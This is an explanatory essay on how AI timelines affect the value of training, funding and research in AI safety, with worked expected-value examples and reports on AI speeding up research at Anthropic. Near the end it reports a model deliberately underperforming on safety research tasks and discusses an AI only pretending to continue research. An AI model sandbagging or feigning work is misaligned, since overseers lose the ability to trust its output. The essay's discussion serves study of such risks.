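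People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover should tentatively prepare for AI arriving in 2045. Their work matters only if there is no takeover, and Forethought thinks takeover is less likely when there is more time to prepare. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% if AI arrives in 2027 and 80% if it arrives in 2045. If better political institutions would make a future without takeover one point more valuable, they add an expected 0.6 points in the earlier case and 0.8 in the later one. But if AI has a 40% chance of arriving in 2027 and only a 15% chance of arriving in 2045, the expected gains are 0.24 and 0.12. Someone who expects AI very soon should therefore still prepare for 2027, even though the same work would do more good if AI came later.

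Longer timelines also give the field more time to grow. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and many of its recruits, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates it would be two to six times as large in eight years and about six to 55 times as large in 18. Other people would have more resources too, so the risk might be lower by then and an extra researcher might have less left to do. Today's safety researchers could also lose influence if governments take over AI development or if China leads it.

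The researchers describe many of their estimates as guesses, and Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily make 2027 the best scenario. Forethought also seems to have made a small arithmetic mistake. Mia's four chances for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, so the future would be worth about 1.75 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2045 one, rather than the reported 1.93 times. This doesn't change the order of the scenarios. More importantly, the estimates cover only the future after a takeover has been avoided, so they don't directly measure how much anyone can reduce the risk of one.

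An older model also supports separate advice for funders. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer calculated spending rates of 5% to 35% a year, depending on AGI's arrival date and the difficulty of the safety problem. If safety was hard, the best rate for the rest of the decade was about 35% a year with a median arrival date of 2030, but only about 8% with a median of 2040. If safety was easy, the rates were 25% and 18%.

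A hard problem was therefore a reason to spend faster when little time was left, but with more time it was a reason to save until there was enough money to make a real difference. In unusual cases, the best strategy in the model was to save for a late date even though AGI would probably arrive early. One such case was when success was very unlikely soon but much easier after more preparation. The inputs are now four years old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

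### A mentor who does not know the date

In the earlier example, training someone takes a quarter of a year of the mentor's time. Half of trainees stay, and after two years those who stay produce half as much as the mentor. Now suppose that transformative AI could arrive in 2, 5 or 15 years, and that a year of the mentor's work would be worth 10, 3 or 1 units respectively. These numbers are illustrative.

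Assume first that the three dates have probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. If the mentor does research instead of training someone, the expected value is

0.25 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.85.

Training adds nothing if AI arrives in two years, 0.75 years of the mentor's work if it arrives in five, and 3.25 years if it arrives in 15. Its expected value is

0.2 × 0 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.75 × 3 + 0.5 × 3.25 × 1 = 2.3.

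The mentor should take the trainee. If the probabilities are instead 60%, 30% and 10%, research rises to 1.75 and training falls to 1.0, so the mentor should do research. If the five-year date keeps its 30% chance, research becomes the better choice once the chance of arrival in two years passes about 46%.

That threshold lies inside the 35% to 65% range that Lifland and colleagues give for arrival before 2028, so two members of the same forecasting group could reasonably give a mentor opposite advice. The group's milestone and deadline differ a little from those in the example.

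This reversal depends on both the probabilities and the leverage. If a year of work were worth the same whenever AI arrived, training would beat research by more than two to one, even with a 60% chance of arrival in two years. If the values were 3, 1.5 and 1, training would still narrowly win, 0.66 to 0.59. So someone who accepts the new forecasts but doubts that early work has much more leverage could keep training people.

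Using only the median date would also mislead the mentor. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the median is two years, and training seems worthless on that timeline. But its expected value is 1.0, all of which comes from the other two dates, which have a combined chance of 40%.

Being able to stop early also makes training more attractive. If clear evidence emerged after one year that AI was only a year away, the mentor could return to full-time research, having spent only half the planned time on training. In the 60% case, this would cut the value of the research given up from 1.75 to 1.0, which is also the value of the training. But the evidence would have to come in time, and Ord doubts that it will.

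### How supply changes the result

The mentor's calculation assumed that half the trainees stay and find work. If there are few jobs, or few people willing to do them for long, training does much less good. The table shows how other assumptions affect the result.

| Assumptions about the trainee | Training, 20/30/50 | Training, 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| One in ten stays or finds a job | 0.46 | 0.2 |
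| Half would have joined anyway, and training takes four years | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Useful after six months | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Value of the mentor's research instead | 0.85 | 1.75 |

If only one trainee in ten stays and finds work, training is the worse choice even with a 50% chance that AI is 15 years away. With those longer timelines, at least 18% of trainees must stay and find work for training to be the better choice. With the shorter timelines, the figure is nearly 88%, which is higher than the 80% that MATS reports for its past fellows.

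If there are trained people but too few jobs, the same calculation shows that a new job that raises a trainee's chance of doing the work from 10% to 50% adds 1.84 units with the longer timelines and 0.8 with the shorter ones. A funder who pays only for more training would get none of this gain. The calculation leaves out the trainee's salary, so the funder would still have to compare the job with other uses of the money.

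Training is worthwhile with either set of probabilities if recruits become useful after six months. They might be security engineers, experienced managers or researchers from a neighbouring field. Even if AI arrives in two years, such a recruit has a year and a half to contribute, while the original trainee has no time. So when timelines shorten, a field that still has jobs to fill should turn to more experienced recruits before it gives up recruiting. This resembles the 2025 advice to university groups, except that how soon a person can become useful matters more than whether they are a graduate student.

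Each figure is for one more trainee in a field that is already training others. If every mentor switched to research, the field would have few new researchers in 15 years, and the next trainee would be worth much more. The field can also divide the work, so that mentors who are especially good at research focus on short timelines while better teachers take the trainees.

A study of how to divide researchers among different risks produces results much sooner than a trainee does. The study in the earlier example took two researcher-years and gained an average of one researcher-year per year. If four people finish it in six months, it is worth 14.3 units with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, compared with 6.8 for two years of direct research. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, it is worth 14.5, compared with 14 for direct research.

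The study's estimated value is so high partly because the calculation counts its benefits for up to 14 and a half years. If somebody else would have found the same improvement three years after the study ended, its value falls to 7.2 units with the longer timelines, still slightly more than the direct research. With the shorter timelines, its value falls to 12 units, and the four researchers would do better to keep working on safety.

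Those comparisons assume that all four would otherwise do safety research. Four economists who would never have done so could do the study instead, with a safety researcher advising them for a quarter of a year. The direct research lost would then be worth 0.85 units with the longer timelines and 1.75 with the shorter ones, far less than the study is worth in either case.

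## Whether AI will do the work that people are being trained for

Training someone for safety research can prove pointless even if transformative AI is many years away. AI systems may learn to do that research before they can change civilisation, and a person who starts training now could finish just as employers stop needing people to do it.

### The argument against training more people

In the mentor and trainee example, suppose transformative AI arrives after ten years. If AI takes over the trainee's kind of research after four years, the trainee has two useful years instead of eight, and the training returns twice the mentor's time rather than eight times. If AI takes over after two years, the training returns nothing.

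The argument is strongest if developers can build an AI system that does alignment research safely, and so fast and cheaply that human researchers have little to add. Nobody has shown that this is possible. A system able to make superintelligence safe might have to be dangerous itself, and people would then have to keep working until they either solved alignment or lost control. But some people in the field once expected any AI able to do scientific research to be able to take over as well, and current models can do some basic safety research without a takeover having followed.

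If an AI system that can do alignment research is possible, the most important question is whether AI companies build it, use it for that research and act on its results before they build anything they can't control. Someone who has just finished a machine-learning course would have little influence over that. The companies would need a few people to manage the AI systems doing the research, and would presumably choose those with experience.

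Short timelines reduce the value of training more than the value of research. If AI takes over a certain kind of study in June, an experienced researcher who finished one in March has still produced something, but a trainee halfway through a fellowship has not. However, there may be a period of weeks to years when people work alongside AI systems, and a trainee who finishes during it can still contribute.

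Dai objects to saving money for later because there would be too few people to hire, but that objection disappears if funders can buy research from AI. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AI work equal to a junior researcher's year costs $100,000 today and the price halves every year. The $40,800 that MATS spends on an additional fellow would buy about five months of that work now, 1.6 years of it in two years' time and 6.5 years of it in four. However, a funder who waits four years gets no research in the meantime.

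### How much research AI already does

The best public evidence comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which moved many forecasts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

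The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

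METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and might help its competitors speed up their own work. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

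Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling each researcher's work, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI capabilities improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise four to nine times, which is the square of the speed-up in methods. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times.

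Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that only labour has increased. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more computing power for the tests. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45,

up to a constant. In this model, doubling the computing power for research raises the pace by 37% even if nobody works any faster. Once Tadepalli accounts for such growth, AI's share of the speed-up falls from 80% to less than half. The model also matters to a funder who hopes to buy AI labour. Ten times the labour with the same computing power gives only about 3.5 times the progress, so the funder would have to pay for experiments as well.

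Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration, which Cotra summarises as observing or expecting progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly explaining the difference. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version made this claim less firmly, giving a central estimate of just under two and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

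On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to a document from the day before, Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 itself met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns where the company's research is heading, not a single model.

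None of these figures measures safety research. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it may not carry over to more complex work. If safety research speeds up less than capability research, safety researchers become more valuable for a while. Suppose a dangerous system and the methods needed to control it are each four years away at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace of capability research but makes safety research only 20% faster, the system arrives after two years, when safety researchers have done 2.4 of the four years' work needed to control it.

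### Having ideas and checking them

AI has also changed how scientists in other fields spend their time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Scientists also spent a lot of time verifying AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as experiments and validation.

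Google employees led the study, and the scientists estimated their own hours. Even taken at face value, seven hours saved would let someone with a 40-hour week do about 18% more, far less than the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff describe. This is probably partly because biologists have to wait for cells to grow, whereas most experiments at an AI company run on computers. Anthropic's staff also have models that nobody else can use. Technical safety research is more like Anthropic's work than like biology, so its delays are more likely to come from judging results than from waiting for them. This comparison is an inference, because the survey did not examine safety researchers separately.

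A case described by Google DeepMind shows that an AI system can produce the right hypothesis quickly and still leave researchers to confirm it by experiment. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade with his team working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to an AI system called Co-Scientist without giving it his unpublished answer. Within two days it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the first matched his own. He thought having that hypothesis at the start would have saved years. But he could recognise it as correct at once only because his team had already done the experiments, whereas another laboratory would still have had to test all five.

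The time spent on checking limits how much AI can speed up a project. If checking takes a fifth of the time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes at most five times as fast, or twice as fast if checking takes half the time. AI can do some of the checking too, but then somebody has to decide whether to trust its checks.

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can do nearly all of the checking. If a theorem and its proof are written in a formal language, a program can confirm that each step follows from the rules. This check is just as reliable when the author is careless or a machine. People still need to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended, but this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

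No program can check a claim about what the future should look like, or about how to divide researchers between two risks. A strategy gets one trial, often years later, and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. Several AI systems might agree on an answer only because they learned from the same texts. An expert can look for gaps in an AI's argument, but might not be able to see them if the system is capable enough. This makes it harder to leave questions of value to aligned AI.

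People aren't necessarily better than AI at philosophical questions about value just because the answers can't be checked by machine. Philosophers can't check one another's conclusions that way either, and they have disagreed about value for more than two thousand years. AI might already be giving better answers, and no one would be able to tell. People may keep this work even if AI can do it, because they want to decide for themselves.

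*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) suggests delegating to AI the safety research tasks that produce a number anyone can verify, such as making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules, or finding a flaw that another team has deliberately hidden in a model. People would still choose which numbers are worth improving, work out how AI could cause harm and interpret surprising results. They would also have to judge whether a method that works on today's models will work on smarter ones, which is hard to score. frmsaul wants a large benchmark of safety research, partly to show researchers which tasks they can hand to which models. Only small benchmarks for particular tasks exist so far.

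Scientists' current habits fit this division. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When scientists were exploring, they often asked ChatGPT to suggest what to study. When they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of its answers, more often when the request needed more expertise. The messages can't show whether the other two-thirds were good enough or whether the scientists checked them elsewhere.

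### Unfinished research as a guide for AI

Even if AI will soon do the research, people can influence which research it does. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that even hopelessly incomplete work helps with this, because AI can continue it. Without such work, people would have to rely more on AI's own judgement about what to pursue. They can direct AI better along a line of research they already partly understand, so progress is valuable even in the last years or months before AI takes over the research.

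Nesov was thinking mainly of agent foundations, the theory of how idealised agents reason and make decisions, which might take people decades to turn into anything practical. His argument applies even if AI is certain to arrive before people could finish, because AI might complete the work in time.

David Manheim agreed with him, but another reader, Charbel-Raphaël, thought that short timelines make such theory perhaps ten times less useful. Working on it also leaves less time for current models or policy. The theory might be wrong, in which case AI could build on a bad idea. And researchers who have spent years on theory have a motive to believe that somebody will finish it.

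Theory can still be worth doing even if the early arrival of AI would reduce its value tenfold. Suppose a theoretical project is worth 10 units if AI arrives late and 1 if it arrives early, while an experiment on current models is worth 3 in either case. The theory is the better choice if the chance of late arrival exceeds about 22%. At 10%, the experiment is better because the theory's expected value is only 1.9.

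Several commenters on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* asked who would direct the AI. One expected the leaders of AI companies to decide, so researchers would need to convince them that their work is worth pursuing. That commenter also advised researchers to build the credentials and contacts that would get them hired to oversee AI agents, and to postpone projects with a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier. Another replied that researchers outside the companies can already use models nearly as good as the best, and that this will continue as long as one leading company sells access.

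Others expected public access to the best models to narrow. A company might stop selling a model that is very useful for cyberattacks, or might earn more by using the model in secret. It might also keep most of its computing power for its own research. If progress is fast enough, the gap between a public model and a private one 90 days ahead could be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

The METR assessment somewhat supports this worry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress hadn't accelerated, apart from one jump. The data from internal models rule that out. A funder who saves money to buy AI research therefore faces the risk that the company with the best AI systems for research may not sell access to them, and better forecasts of AI ability won't remove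 that risk.

A more basic objection is that the AI people want to use may be misaligned. According to frmsaul, OpenAI has caught one of its models deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. An unfinished theory gives little protection against a system that only pretends to continue it. One of Nesov's readers concluded that the most useful preparation is a way to verify an approach, so that people can hand the approach to an AI and judge the results. Such a method would help even people who expect nothing from agent foundations.

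### Which skills lose their value first

The ranking below is an inference. It assumes that AI will first take over work whose results people can check quickly and easily, which is roughly what the evidence from Anthropic and the sciences suggests.

| Kind of work | How people check it | When human skill loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for experiments, improving a score | By computer, in minutes or hours | Soonest |
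| Summarising research, drafting papers | An expert reads the result | Soon |
| Designing experiments, spotting misleading results | Other experts, or a repeat of the experiment | Later |
| Choosing what to measure, deciding which dangers are real | Mostly by later events | Late |
| Judging what is valuable, negotiating, answering for a decision | No agreed check | Last, if people want to keep it |

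Good research judgement may move up the ranking, since AI seems able to acquire some of it with a little extra training. Work that has to follow events as they happen may stay with people longer than its difficulty suggests. One of Nesov's readers gave the example of research on ageing, where much of the work is tracking slow changes over many years. AI can analyse records of those changes quickly, but only if somebody began collecting them early. The same applies to a record of how officials respond to AI incidents between now and 2030.

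The ranking is a problem for training programmes because the skills near the top are the quickest to teach. ARENA can teach someone to run machine-learning experiments in five weeks, but learning which experiments are worth running takes years, and people have usually learned it by running many under supervision. If AI does the routine experiments, newcomers lose much of that practice, and employers have less reason to pay for it. A programme could respond by giving trainees AI-written studies with known flaws and seeing which ones they find. Nobody knows whether this would develop judgement as well as an apprenticeship does.

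AI also changes what is scarce. If each researcher can start ten times as many projects, the field runs short of people able to decide which results to believe. AI could then produce a first answer to a question that could wait in a single afternoon, but a reviewer would still have to spend time checking it.

If AI takes over the trainee's work after four years, the value of the training depends heavily on whether the trainee can move to another job. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the trainee can switch to checking AI's research, and would be as productive there, relative to the mentor, as before. The six years left before transformative AI arrives would then add the equivalent of an expected 0.75 years of the mentor's work to the original 0.5, so the training would return five times the mentor's time it took, instead of twice. A mentor can raise the chance of a successful switch by having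 the trainee review AI's work from the first month.
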